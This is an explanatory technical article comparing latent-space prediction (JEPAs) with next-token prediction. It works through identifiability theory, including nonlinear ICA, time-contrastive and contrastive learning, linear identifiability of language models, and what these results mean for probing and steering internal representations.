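# Latent-space prediction and token prediction compared: which makes a model's internal variables easier to identify and interpret?

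## What are the two training objectives, and what would it mean to recover a latent variable?

Developers train most large neural networks to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest, adjusting the network's parameters to reduce the error. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A newer family of models, trained mostly on images and video, instead predicts a learned summary of the hidden part, a vector of numbers that the network itself computes. Both kinds of training produce internal vectors, called representations, and anyone who wants to check or control a model would like to know what the numbers in them stand for. Whether one training objective makes that easier is partly a question for the theory of identifiability, the mathematical study of when, and how exactly, the unobserved quantities that generated the data (latent variables) can be recovered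 from it.

Suppose a robot's camera views a table with a cup and a knife on it, and each object can slide along its own track. Let a be the position of the cup and b the position of the knife, each measured from the middle of its track. These positions are latent variables because they generate the data but the camera does not record them directly. Together they form z = (a, b). The camera image is the observation x = g(z), where the observation map g covers everything that turns positions into pixels, including lens, lighting and shadows. Someone who has only the images knows neither g nor z. An encoder f turns the image into a representation. The composite h(z) = f(g(z)) relates the true positions to the learned representation, so any claim that the representation recovers z is a claim about h.

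### Predicting tokens and predicting representations

Suppose the robot also keeps a written log. A language model reads the text so far, x, computes f(x), and compares it with a stored output vector u(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The table of these vectors is the unembedding. The probability of each token is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·u(y′)), summed over all tokens y′,

and training minimises the average of −log p(y | x) for the token that really came next, a score known as cross-entropy. If the log reads "the cup is on the" and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.9, it pays 0.11 when "left" follows. Had it given "left" only 0.1, it would pay 2.30.

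Latent prediction needs two related observations, a context x_c and a target x_t. They might be neighbouring video frames, or the visible and masked parts of one image. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the generic loss, which with q for the predictor network reads

L = ‖q(f(x_c)) − sg(f(x_t))‖².

Here sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the training step treats the target's representation as a constant. Models of this design are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, and have no decoder to reconstruct pixels. Some versions drop the predictor and make the two representations similar by minimizing the alignment loss, which is the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², where z and z′ are the latent variables behind the two observations of a positive pair.

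In next-token prediction, the target comes from the data. The log contains "left" or "right", and changing the network doesn't change which. An encoder that gave every context the same vector could do no better than predict the overall frequency of each word. If "left" and "right" are equally common, its loss is log 2, about 0.69, at every such point in the text, while an encoder that keeps track of the cup can get close to zero. In latent prediction, the network produces both the prediction and the target. If f maps every image to the zero vector and q maps zero to zero, the loss is exactly zero, its minimum, but the representation contains no information about the images. This failure is called collapse. In a milder version, shrinking all representations to a tenth of their size and adjusting the predictor to match cuts the loss a hundredfold, although the model has learned nothing new.

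The stop-gradient changes the path that training takes, but the constant solution remains a minimum, so designers usually add something that rules it out. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes one remedy, VICReg, which penalises any coordinate whose spread across a batch of examples falls below a threshold and pushes the covariance between coordinates towards zero. LeJEPA, a recent JEPA, instead uses a regulariser called SIGReg that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution.

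Besides keeping training stable, these additions can also influence which representation the model learns. *Social-JEPA* points out that a model with zero prediction error still has zero error if we replace its encoder f with Af, where A is any invertible matrix, and change its predictor to undo A before predicting and reapply it afterwards. So prediction error alone doesn't favor a representation with one coordinate for the cup over one that mixes the cup and knife. Any preference has to come from the regularizer, the architecture or the data.

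### The case for predicting representations

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the JEPA in 2022. The argument for it is that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because a vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video. Dawid and LeCun note that a network forced to output a single frame predicts a blurry average of the possible ones. Suppose light glints unpredictably off the robot's knife. A network that predicts pixels is penalized for every glint it gets wrong and uses capacity trying to predict them. A JEPA can learn an encoder that leaves out the glints and keeps the positions. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature without describing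 each molecule's position and velocity.

As a claim about interpretability, this is a hypothesis with gaps. It contrasts latent prediction with predicting pixels, and LeCun grants in the same conversation that for language, predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem", so the argument gives little reason to expect worse internal variables in a language model. Leaving out detail also doesn't ensure that the encoder organizes the rest well. It could drop the glints and still store the two positions so mixed together that they are very hard to separate. An overseer may also care about unpredictable things. If people keep picking up the knife at random moments, its position is hard to predict, and the loss gives the encoder a reason to drop the knife as well.

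### A ladder of recovery

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition in which an encoder identifies the latent variables up to a class of transformations if h belongs to that class. A smaller class makes the claim stronger. Four classes matter for comparing the two objectives.

At the weakest level of recovery, the information is present but nonlinearly scrambled, and the map h is invertible but otherwise arbitrary. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a spiral as one of its test cases. The spiral rotates each point (a, b) about the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. With the knife at 0, a cup at 0.5 maps to (0, 0.5), a cup at 1 to (−1, 0), and a cup at 2 to (2, 0). The rotation preserves each point's distance from the origin, so anyone who knows the rule can reverse it.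 But no weighted sum of the two new coordinates gives the cup's position.

An auditor who accepts any decoder, however complex, can "find" almost anything in a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a standard test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The test swaps part of the network's internal state for the state it would have had on another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that every network matches every algorithm if the map between them can be any invertible function. Their maps reached 100% on this test even with randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing.

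The next level up is linear recovery, h(z) = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix. For example, the coordinates might be 2a + b and a + 2b. If there is no noise, we can solve for A and c using three images whose known positions don't all lie on one line in the (a, b) plane. The same formula then works for every other image.

Orthogonal recovery is the special case h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Q preserves distances, so the representations of two similar table layouts are as close together as the layouts' latent variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that LeJEPA achieves orthogonal recovery when the latent variables are Gaussian and some further conditions hold.

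Component-wise recovery is the strongest form: each coordinate follows one latent variable, up to order and sign or rescaling, as in (−b, 2a). *DSReg* (2026), a method that builds on LeJEPA, aims for this. Some theorems also allow each coordinate to be a smooth invertible function of one latent variable, such as the cup's position. The variables then stay separate, but the map is no longer linear, so this case is neither strictly stronger nor strictly weaker than linear recovery.

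The difference between the top two rungs matters when you edit a representation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the coordinates into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, up to sign. With the cup at a = 3 and the knife at b = 1, the representation is (2.83, 1.41). Raising only the first coordinate by 1.41 increases a + b from 4 to 6 and leaves a − b at 2, which moves the cup to 4 and the knife to 2. The rotation preserves every distance and loses no information, but each coordinate now depends on both objects.

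### Scoring recovery with R² and MCC

Experiments with known latent variables mostly report one of two scores, R² or the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) explains how to compute both. R² measures how well the best linear formula predicts the true variables from the representation. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the formula's summed squared errors to the total variation of the true variables. MCC matches learned coordinates one to one with true variables, using the pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages the absolute correlations over the pairs.

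If the positions of cup and knife are independent, Gaussian and equally variable, the scores come out as follows.

| Recovery | Learned coordinates | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | the spiral | about 0.01 | about 0.10 |
| Linear | 2a + b, a + 2b | 1 | 0.89 |
| Orthogonal | (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Component-wise | −b, 2a | 1 | 1 |

R² distinguishes the spiral from the cases above it but does not distinguish those cases from one another, so a perfect R² cannot show that a model represents cup and knife in separate coordinates. MCC does detect mixing, but it does not rise steadily up the ladder. The lopsided linear mixture scores higher than the rotation because each of the mixture's coordinates depends mostly on one object.

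Joshi and colleagues show that MCC can also approach 1 when the encoder mixes the true variables, if those variables are correlated. If cup and knife positions have a correlation of 0.9, the mixture 2a + b, a + 2b scores 0.99. The exact 45-degree turn is an exception, scoring only 0.60, because its second coordinate cancels what the two positions share. Small samples inflate MCC as well. In one of their tests, with half as many coordinates as samples, a representation of pure noise scored 0.83, while R² stayed near zero. MCC can also fail to detect a missing variable. If the two positions are uncorrelated, an encoder that encodes the cup's position perfectly and omits the knife's has an R² of only 0.5, but its MCC is 1 because only one pair can be formed.

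### What auditing and steering need

Whether h recovers a variable depends on how h relates to the world. Auditing and steering are things we do with the representation, and they call for different rungs. Auditing uses it to check, for example, whether it encodes that the knife is near the edge. Steering intervenes, for example by editing the representation so that the robot acts as if the knife were elsewhere.

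An auditor who knows what to look for and has labelled examples can work with linear recovery, because a linear probe (a linear formula fitted to those examples) undoes the mixing. But Klindt and colleagues call linear identifiability necessary but not sufficient for faithful probing. For example, if the knife in every labelled scene sits exactly as far right as the cup sits left, infinitely many formulas fit the examples equally well, and most of them fail once the knife moves independently of the cup. An auditor without labels, who hopes to learn what a model represents by inspecting its coordinates one at a time, needs component-wise recovery.

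The same distinction applies to steering. If the matrix A is known, we can move the knife by 1 and leave everything else in place by adding the second column of A, which is (0.71, −0.71) for the 45-degree turn. Controlling each object through a single learned coordinate requires the strongest level of recovery. Planning can work with a weaker level. Klindt and colleagues prove that with orthogonal recovery, a planner finds the same actions at the same cost as in the true coordinates, provided that rotation leaves the cost unchanged. Distance to a goal layout meets this condition, but a penalty for moving the knife does not, because it singles out one axis.

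All of this assumes that the rest of the network uses the variable in the way the representation stores it, but evidence from language models casts doubt on that assumption. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They extracted features from two small language models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Most features tracked only one concept, but steering the best feature for one concept often shifted other concepts too.

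Steering can also succeed without recovering a latent variable. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that infinitely many vectors steer a model equally well, because some changes to a representation have, to a first approximation, no effect on the output. In two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made a negligible difference to traits such as formality and politeness. The algebra is sound, but the experiments are harder to interpret because two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions also gave similar sentiment scores, as they would if neither had much effect.

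### Identified and understood

A person may not be able to interpret a variable even when a theorem guarantees that it can be recovered. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives principal component analysis as a familiar example. The method finds the directions along which data vary most, and these are well defined, but often nobody can say what they mean. Sometimes there is also more than one right set of variables to find. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit with temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Physical laws leave only two of the four free to vary, so temperature and current alone describe the circuit completely, as does the full list, and which description is useful depends on who is using it.

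A model's variables can also be understandable without being identifiable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, whose features may be readable even though another training run could have produced a different set. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several incompatible explanations for one tiny network that computes exclusive-or, each consistent with the network's behaviour, and raises the question of whether a unique explanation is necessary or even possible. Any explanation that keeps predicting correctly may be enough for an engineer who wants to know when the robot will stop short of the knife. That is less reassuring to an auditor who has to certify that the robot represents the knife at all, since another explanation of the same behaviour might not involve the knife.

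## Why can latent variables not be recovered from data alone, and what extra information helps?

Identifiability theorems for both objectives build on independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals. ICA assumes that the latent variables are independent, so the cup's position gives no information about the knife's. It looks for a transformation of the observations whose outputs are also independent. Whether those outputs are the original variables depends on the observation map and on how the variables are distributed.

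### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian exception

If two crude sensors replace the robot's camera, and each reports a weighted sum of the two positions, the observation map is a 2 × 2 matrix with four unknown entries. The covariance matrix of the two readings has only three distinct entries, so covariance alone can't determine the map. Whitening the readings still leaves an unknown rotation.

ICA finds the rotation from the shape of the data. If each object spends equal time at every point of its track, the pairs (a, b) fill a square, and the whitened readings fill a square turned by some angle. Turning that square until its edges line up with the axes separates the cup from the knife. In practice, an algorithm looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, because adding independent variables generally brings the result closer to a Gaussian. For example, excess kurtosis, a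 measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is −1.2 for a uniform variable and −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture (a + b)/√2, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 0. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, lists the order, scale and offset of the variables as impossible for any method to determine from the mixture.

If both positions are Gaussian, the whitened readings form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. More data doesn't help, since every rotation of the true variables fits equally well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem to classical factor analysis, where statisticians call it factor rotation. The classical theorem allows at most one Gaussian variable.

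### With a nonlinear map, independence is not enough

Real cameras are nonlinear, and once the observation map can be any smooth invertible function, ICA can no longer recover the latent variables, even if they are non-Gaussian. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. We could instead keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or start from some other combination of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent variables, and we can stretch each variable separately to give it any distribution we like.

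Georges Darmois published this construction in the early 1950s. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen used it, along with a second construction, to show that the nonlinear problem has infinitely many independent solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could be considered an independent component.

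The second construction scrambles the latent variables without changing their distribution. The spiral from the previous section, which turns each point by π times its distance from the origin, does this to a Gaussian pair. Suppose a and b are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density,

p(a, b) = exp(−(a² + b²)/2) / 2π,

depends only on the distance r from the origin. In polar coordinates the spiral sends (r, θ) to (r, θ + πr), which slides each circle around itself by a fixed angle. Points that were evenly spread around the circle remain evenly spread, and no point changes its distance. So the output has exactly the same density as the input and is again a pair of independent standard Gaussians. But if the cup moves from 0.5 to 1 while the knife stays at 0, the output moves from (0, 0.5) to (−1, 0), and both coordinates change.

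If m denotes the spiral, then a world with positions z and observation map g produces the same images, equally often, as a world with positions m(z) and an observation map that first undoes m and then applies g. Even someone who has infinitely many images and knows that the positions are independent standard Gaussians can't tell which world the images came from.

Knowing part of the map may not help either. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe a similar twist for variables spread uniformly over a cube. The twist doesn't move points near the cube's faces, so even knowing the correct latent variables for every observation there wouldn't rule it out.

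### The end of assumption-free disentanglement

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each underlying factor has its own coordinate, from unlabelled images. They usually used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image as a short vector, reconstructs the image from it, and pushes the vectors towards a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian with independent coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentangled representations cannot be learned from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

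Their theorem shows that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every output depend on every input. The proof converts each variable to a standard Gaussian, rotates the result, and converts back. Suppose the cup and knife positions are uniform between 0 and 1, with the cup at 0.84 and the knife at 0.50. These convert to Gaussian values of about 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation gives 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76. Across all scenes, the new values are still uniform and independent, but each now depends on both objects' positions. The same method works for any non-Gaussian distribution, so the remedy for linear mixtures fails here.

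Despite such a theorem, real networks might still happen to learn the unscrambled solution. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image data sets. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The seed mattered enough that models with poor settings often outscored models with good ones.

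They also found no way to identify the runs that happened to disentangle well without using labels, since reconstruction error and other label-free scores showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings chosen for their high disentanglement score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tested with a new seed on the same data set and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure also changed.

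The percentages come from one family of methods with one network architecture on fairly simple images, so they are weak evidence of the size of the seed effect in a large video model. The theorem is broader and implies that any method that sees only independent samples needs some further assumption to guarantee recovery, whether it predicts pixels, tokens or representations. Locatello and colleagues suggested looking at temporal structure, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka had already shown can help with recovery.

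### What time adds

The spiral goes undetected because it preserves a single round cloud of points. Suppose instead that the camera films the table on three days. On Monday, the positions of the cup and knife both have a standard deviation of 1. On Tuesday, people push the cup around more, and its standard deviation rises to 2. On Wednesday, the cup's standard deviation returns to 1 and the knife's rises to 2. The spiral still preserves Monday's cloud, but it winds Tuesday's elongated cloud into curved arms, so the two output coordinates are no longer independent. To go undetected, a scramble must now keep the coordinates independent on all three days.

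Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method. They cut a time series into segments and trained a network to predict which segment each observation came from. The network gives segment τ the score w_τ·f(x) + b_τ and converts the scores to probabilities with the same exponential formula that a language model uses. The segment takes the place of the next token, and w_τ that of the unembedding vector u(y).

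Why should guessing the day reveal the cup's position? With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible classifier's scores equal the log-likelihood ratios. For segments of equal length, with the first segment's score fixed at zero,

w_τ·f(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x).

Each log-density on the right has two parts. One is the log-density of the latent variables in that segment, and the other measures how much the observation map stretches or squeezes space around x. We don't know the stretching term, because we don't know g. But the same camera recorded every segment, so the term is the same on both sides of the minus sign and cancels. The right-hand side then depends only on how the latent variables' distributions differ between segments. For Tuesday against Monday it is

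(−a²/8 − log 2) − (−a²/2) = 0.375a² − 0.69.

The knife does not appear because its distribution was the same on both days. The answer for Wednesday against Monday is 0.375b² − 0.69. So the network has to compute a² and b², at least up to a linear mixture, to guess the day as well as possible.

The general theorem assumes that each variable's log-density in segment τ has the form λ_i(τ)q(z_i), plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For Gaussians with mean zero, q(z) = −z²/2 and λ is one over the variance. Writing q(z) for the vector of all the q(z_i) and stacking the equations for all segments gives

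L q(z) = W f(x) + β,

where row τ of L contains the differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1), row τ of W is w_τ, and β collects the constants. If the columns of L are linearly independent, we can solve for q(z), and the result is an invertible linear function of the representation f(x). The q(z_i) are independent and can't be Gaussian, because q has an upper limit, so ordinary linear ICA separates them.

The condition on L means that the variances must not all change in step. If the variances for the cup and knife always rose and fell together, the log-likelihood ratios would depend only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. The spiral leaves this distance unchanged, so it would still be a counterexample.

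Time-contrastive learning leaves some ambiguity even when the condition holds. In the Gaussian example it finds a², which determines how far the cup is from the middle of its track but not which side it is on. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign can be recovered in principle, because the observation map is invertible, but they concede that doing so may be very difficult.

In simulations with 20 latent variables, the method recovered the q(z_i) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures on which the comparison methods failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with deeper mixing networks. The method also learned features from recordings of the brain's magnetic field in nine resting volunteers. A linear classifier using these features identified the type of stimulus the volunteers received in separate sessions more accurately than one using features from the other methods.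 This shows that the features are useful, but it can't confirm that the method recovered the true latent variables, because those are unknown for brain recordings.

In 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka published a second method, permutation-contrastive learning, for variables whose statistics stay the same over time. It trains a network to tell whether two observations are neighbours in time or the second comes from a random moment. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the method relies on each variable depending on its own past and not on the others' past, so independence has to hold across every time lag. If the dependence on the past is strong enough and far enough from Gaussian, the theorem shows that each variable can be recovered up to a monotonic rescaling, which is component-wise recovery in the looser, nonlinear sense.

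### Labels, pairs and augmentations

The derivation does not require the segments to be periods of time. Any recorded variable that changes the latent distributions could play the same role, such as the patient's identity in a medical study or the country in an international survey. Researchers call this an auxiliary variable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2020) used one to introduce the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, which is an ordinary VAE except that the assumed distribution of the latent variables depends on the auxiliary variable. The paper's theorem also allows for noise in the observations, provided the noise has a known distribution.

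The iVAE needs the latent variables to be independent for each value of the auxiliary variable, and their distributions must vary enough from one value to the next. It then recovers each variable up to a function of that variable alone, which in the simplest models may again lose the sign. The independence assumption is demanding. If people usually pick up the knife and the cup together, knowing the day doesn't make their positions independent.

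Roland Zimmermann and colleagues reached a stronger form of recovery in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). In contrastive learning, a network compares representations to identify an observation's true partner, the other half of a positive pair, among many unrelated observations. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that the latent vectors are spread evenly over a sphere. They also assume that, for an observation with latent vector z, the probability that its partner has latent vector z′ is proportional to exp(κ z·z′), where κ sets how close partners tend to be. The encoder also maps observations onto a sphere, and the network scores a candidate partner by the dot product of the two representations.

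With unlimited data and comparisons, the best encoder reproduces these probabilities. The dot product h(z)·h(z′) must then match z·z′ for every pair, so h is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Recovering the latent variables this way doesn't require a linear ICA step.

The remaining rotation comes from the assumed measure of similarity. A second theorem in the same paper replaces the sphere with a bounded region and makes a partner less probable as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates grows. Under this measure, a 45-degree rotation changes the distance of the point (1, 1) from the origin from 2 to 1.41. An encoder that uses the matching distance therefore can't rotate the variables without getting the probabilities wrong, so recovery becomes component-wise. How precisely contrastive learning can recover the variables thus depends on how partners differ in the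 world that produced the data.

Many image models train on pairs made by cropping a picture or changing its colours. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed this practice in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). They divide the latent variables into content, which these augmentations never change, and style, which they sometimes change. An encoder with as many coordinates as there are content variables learns to give both versions of an image the same representation, while spreading its representations as widely as possible to prevent collapse. They prove that such an encoder recovers all of the content and none of the style, even if the latent variables are dependent.

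In exchange, their recovery is much weaker, because they recover the content only up to an arbitrary invertible function. The cup and knife positions could still be wound into a spiral. The augmentation also determines what counts as content. If it shifts the picture sideways, an object's absolute position becomes style, and the encoder discards it.

Permutation-contrastive learning and both of the 2021 results use pairs of representations and need no decoder back to the pixels. They are similar to JEPAs in this way, and the theorem that LeJEPA recovers Gaussian latent variables up to a rotation extends this line of work. Time-contrastive learning, which uses a softmax over segments, more closely resembles next-token prediction. Latent-space prediction and token prediction therefore draw on the same body of theory, and neither is generally exempt from the impossibility result.

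### A guarantee needs both a world and a learner

Besides adding data, we can restrict the observation map. Buchholz and colleagues define identifiability relative to a class of observation maps and a class of latent distributions, and show how much the choice of class matters. If the map preserves angles at small scales, as a rotation or uniform enlargement does, then three or more independent variables are recoverable up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale, provided at most one is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably smooth. If the map only has to preserve volume, recovery fails even when we know the latent distribution exactly. Other theorems restrict which parts of the observation each latent variable can affect.

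Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, give a recent example that needs no pairs or labels. They assume that each latent variable's density has a kink, like the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution, and that the observation map is very smooth (real analytic). A very smooth map from the true variables to the learned ones can't create or remove kinks, so it must match the kinks of the true variables to those of the learned ones. They prove that the learned variables can then differ from the true ones only by reordering, sign changes and shifts.

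The experiments varied the distribution of the latent variables and the type of network separately. With 15 latent variables and a smooth network, the average MCC was 0.97 for Laplace variables and 0.51 for Gaussian ones on the same type of mixture. In a separate test with five Laplace variables, a smooth network scored 0.94, while an otherwise similar piecewise-linear network scored 0.14. Part of that second gap may reflect how hard the two networks are to train, but its direction matches the theorem's prediction, since the kinks in a piecewise-linear network can hide a scrambling of the variables that a smooth network can't.

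Truncating the Laplace distribution at −2 and 2 lowered the score with 15 variables to 0.48, even though the theorem still applies. Manring and Huang explain that on a bounded region, a smooth network can approximate arbitrarily closely a mixing of the variables that the theorem rules out. The exact optimum is unique up to the allowed changes, but training can stop at a wrong solution that fits almost as well.

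A claim such as "contrastive learning recovers the latent variables" is incomplete unless it specifies how the data are generated and the learner's architecture, loss and optimum. For example, time-contrastive learning has a guarantee of recovering the latent variables if the cup on a table moves more on some days and the knife on others, but the same network trained in the same way has no such guarantee if they always move more on the same days.

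## Do two models trained on next-token prediction learn the same representation?

Two laboratories might train language models on the same robot logs, starting from different random weights and perhaps using different architectures. If both models give every possible next word the same probability in every context, then under a mild condition, one model's vectors in the final layer, which feeds the word scores, are the other's multiplied by a fixed matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their proof uses the same cancellation as time-contrastive learning, but it makes no assumptions about latent variables or an observation map.

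### From equal probabilities to a fixed matrix

Let the two models have representations f and f′, each with d coordinates, and unembeddings u and u′. Pick any token y₀ as a reference. When we divide the softmax formula for a token y by the formula for y₀, the sum in the denominator cancels, because it is the same for every token in a given context. Taking logarithms leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)).

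The left-hand side is the log-odds of y against y₀. If the two models agree on all probabilities, they agree on all log-odds, so

f(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)) = f′(x)·(u′(y) − u′(y₀)).

Each token y gives one equation of this kind. Choose d tokens besides the reference, and let the d difference vectors u(y) − u(y₀) be the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the second model in the same way. The d equations then become

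Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x),

and if L is invertible,

f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, which don't change with the context. So the same matrix maps the second model's representation to the first's for any input text.

Three tokens are enough for a representation with two coordinates. Suppose the log reads "the cup is on the" and the only possible next words are "left", "right" and "floor".

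| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "left" | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Vector for "right" | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Vector for "floor" | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Representation of the context | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Scores for the three words | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

With "floor" as the reference, the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the second. The two equations are f₁ = f′₁ + f′₂ and f₂ = f′₂. They do turn (1, 1) into (2, 1). If another context has the representation (−4, 3) in the second model, its representation in the first must be (−1, 3).

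The example also shows how much two representations can differ even when a matrix relates them. The first coordinate is the log-odds of "left" against "floor" in the first model, but of "left" against "right" in the second. Angles can differ too. Two contexts at (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model are perpendicular, but in the second they are at (2, 0) and (−1, 1), 135 degrees apart. Using cosine similarity to judge whether each model treats the contexts as related would give 0 for the first and −0.71 for the second, although the models make identical predictions.

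### When the tokens are not diverse enough

The proof needs L to be invertible, so the differences between token vectors must span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. For A to be invertible, the context representations must also span all d dimensions. These two requirements make up the diversity condition.

Language models easily have enough tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly chosen token vectors satisfy the condition with probability one, though this doesn't prove that trained vectors do.

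*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what happens when it fails. Three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their differences all lie along the vertical axis, so the first coordinate of the representation adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the probabilities. A context at (5, 2) gets the scores 5, 7 and 3. At (−100, 2) it would get −100, −98 and −102, which give the same probabilities. We can therefore replace the first coordinate with any function of the context without changing the predictions. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine term to it, and then no matrix relates the new representation to the old one.

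Their main theorem covers such cases by comparing only the part of each representation that affects the tokens' scores relative to one another. Two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when these parts have the same dimension and an invertible linear map connects them, with a matching map for the token vectors. The rest of each representation can differ in any way.

This relaxed condition also allows comparisons between models of different sizes, which the original theorem doesn't allow. In the three-token example, the effective part is just the second coordinate. A model that stores only that coordinate, with token values 0, 1 and −1, makes the same predictions as the two-dimensional model.

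### Which linear properties all equivalent models share

Linear probes carry over from one model to the other. If a probe with weights w reads some quantity from f, then w·f(x) = w·Af′(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x), so a probe with weights Aᵀw reads the same quantity from f′. In the cup example, the weights (1, −1) give the log-odds of "left" against "right" in the first model, and the weights (1, 0) give them in the second. Steering vectors also carry over, at least in the final layer, where adding v to f′ has the same effect on the predictions as adding Av to f.

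Marconato and colleagues use this kind of argument to ask why researchers find similar linear patterns in so many language models. One pattern they study is relational linearity. Suppose a model reads the sentence "All roads lead to Rome" and then the question "Is the text written in English?" The representation after the question determines the odds of "yes" against "no". The model has relational linearity for this question if, for every sentence, the part of the representation that determines these odds is a linear function, plus a constant, of the representation before the question. Then a linear probe on the sentence's representation alone can predict the model's answer.

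*All or None* proves that if one model has this linear property within its effective part, every model with the same next-token distribution has it too. The theorem doesn't predict whether all or none of these models will have the property, or explain why it arises.

Another familiar pattern is parallelism, where the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" points in the same direction as the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the effective part, two such differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. This condition depends only on the predictions, so all equivalent models share the parallelism. Outside the effective part, the differences may point in any direction.

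That makes some published evidence puzzling. Researchers often display parallelism by applying principal component analysis to the whole representation. If the ineffective part contained large distortions, they would dominate the plot and hide the parallel lines. Since the lines are visible, Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in practice. They suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture and training algorithm, which the theorem leaves out, favor some of the equivalent models over others.

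### Tests on trained models

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds linear combinations of one representation that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of another. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix relates the two. They first trained pairs of small networks to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, using a two-dimensional representation. The correlation rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks to pick out the bottom patch of a small photograph given its top patch. The representations of separately trained networks became more linearly similar as the training set grew and as the networks grew from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

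For language, Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared the final layer and three earlier layers across every pair of models. As they had expected, the final layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. But this is a loose test of their theorem. The version they proved doesn't apply to these four models, which have representations of different sizes and don't make identical predictions. The final layer is also closest to the output, where one would expect models trained on the same task to be most alike anyway.

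### Agreement between models is not recovery of the world

The theorem relates f to f′, but not to z, the cup and knife positions that generated the log. Two models can agree perfectly while both represent the cup's position in a form that no linear probe can decode.

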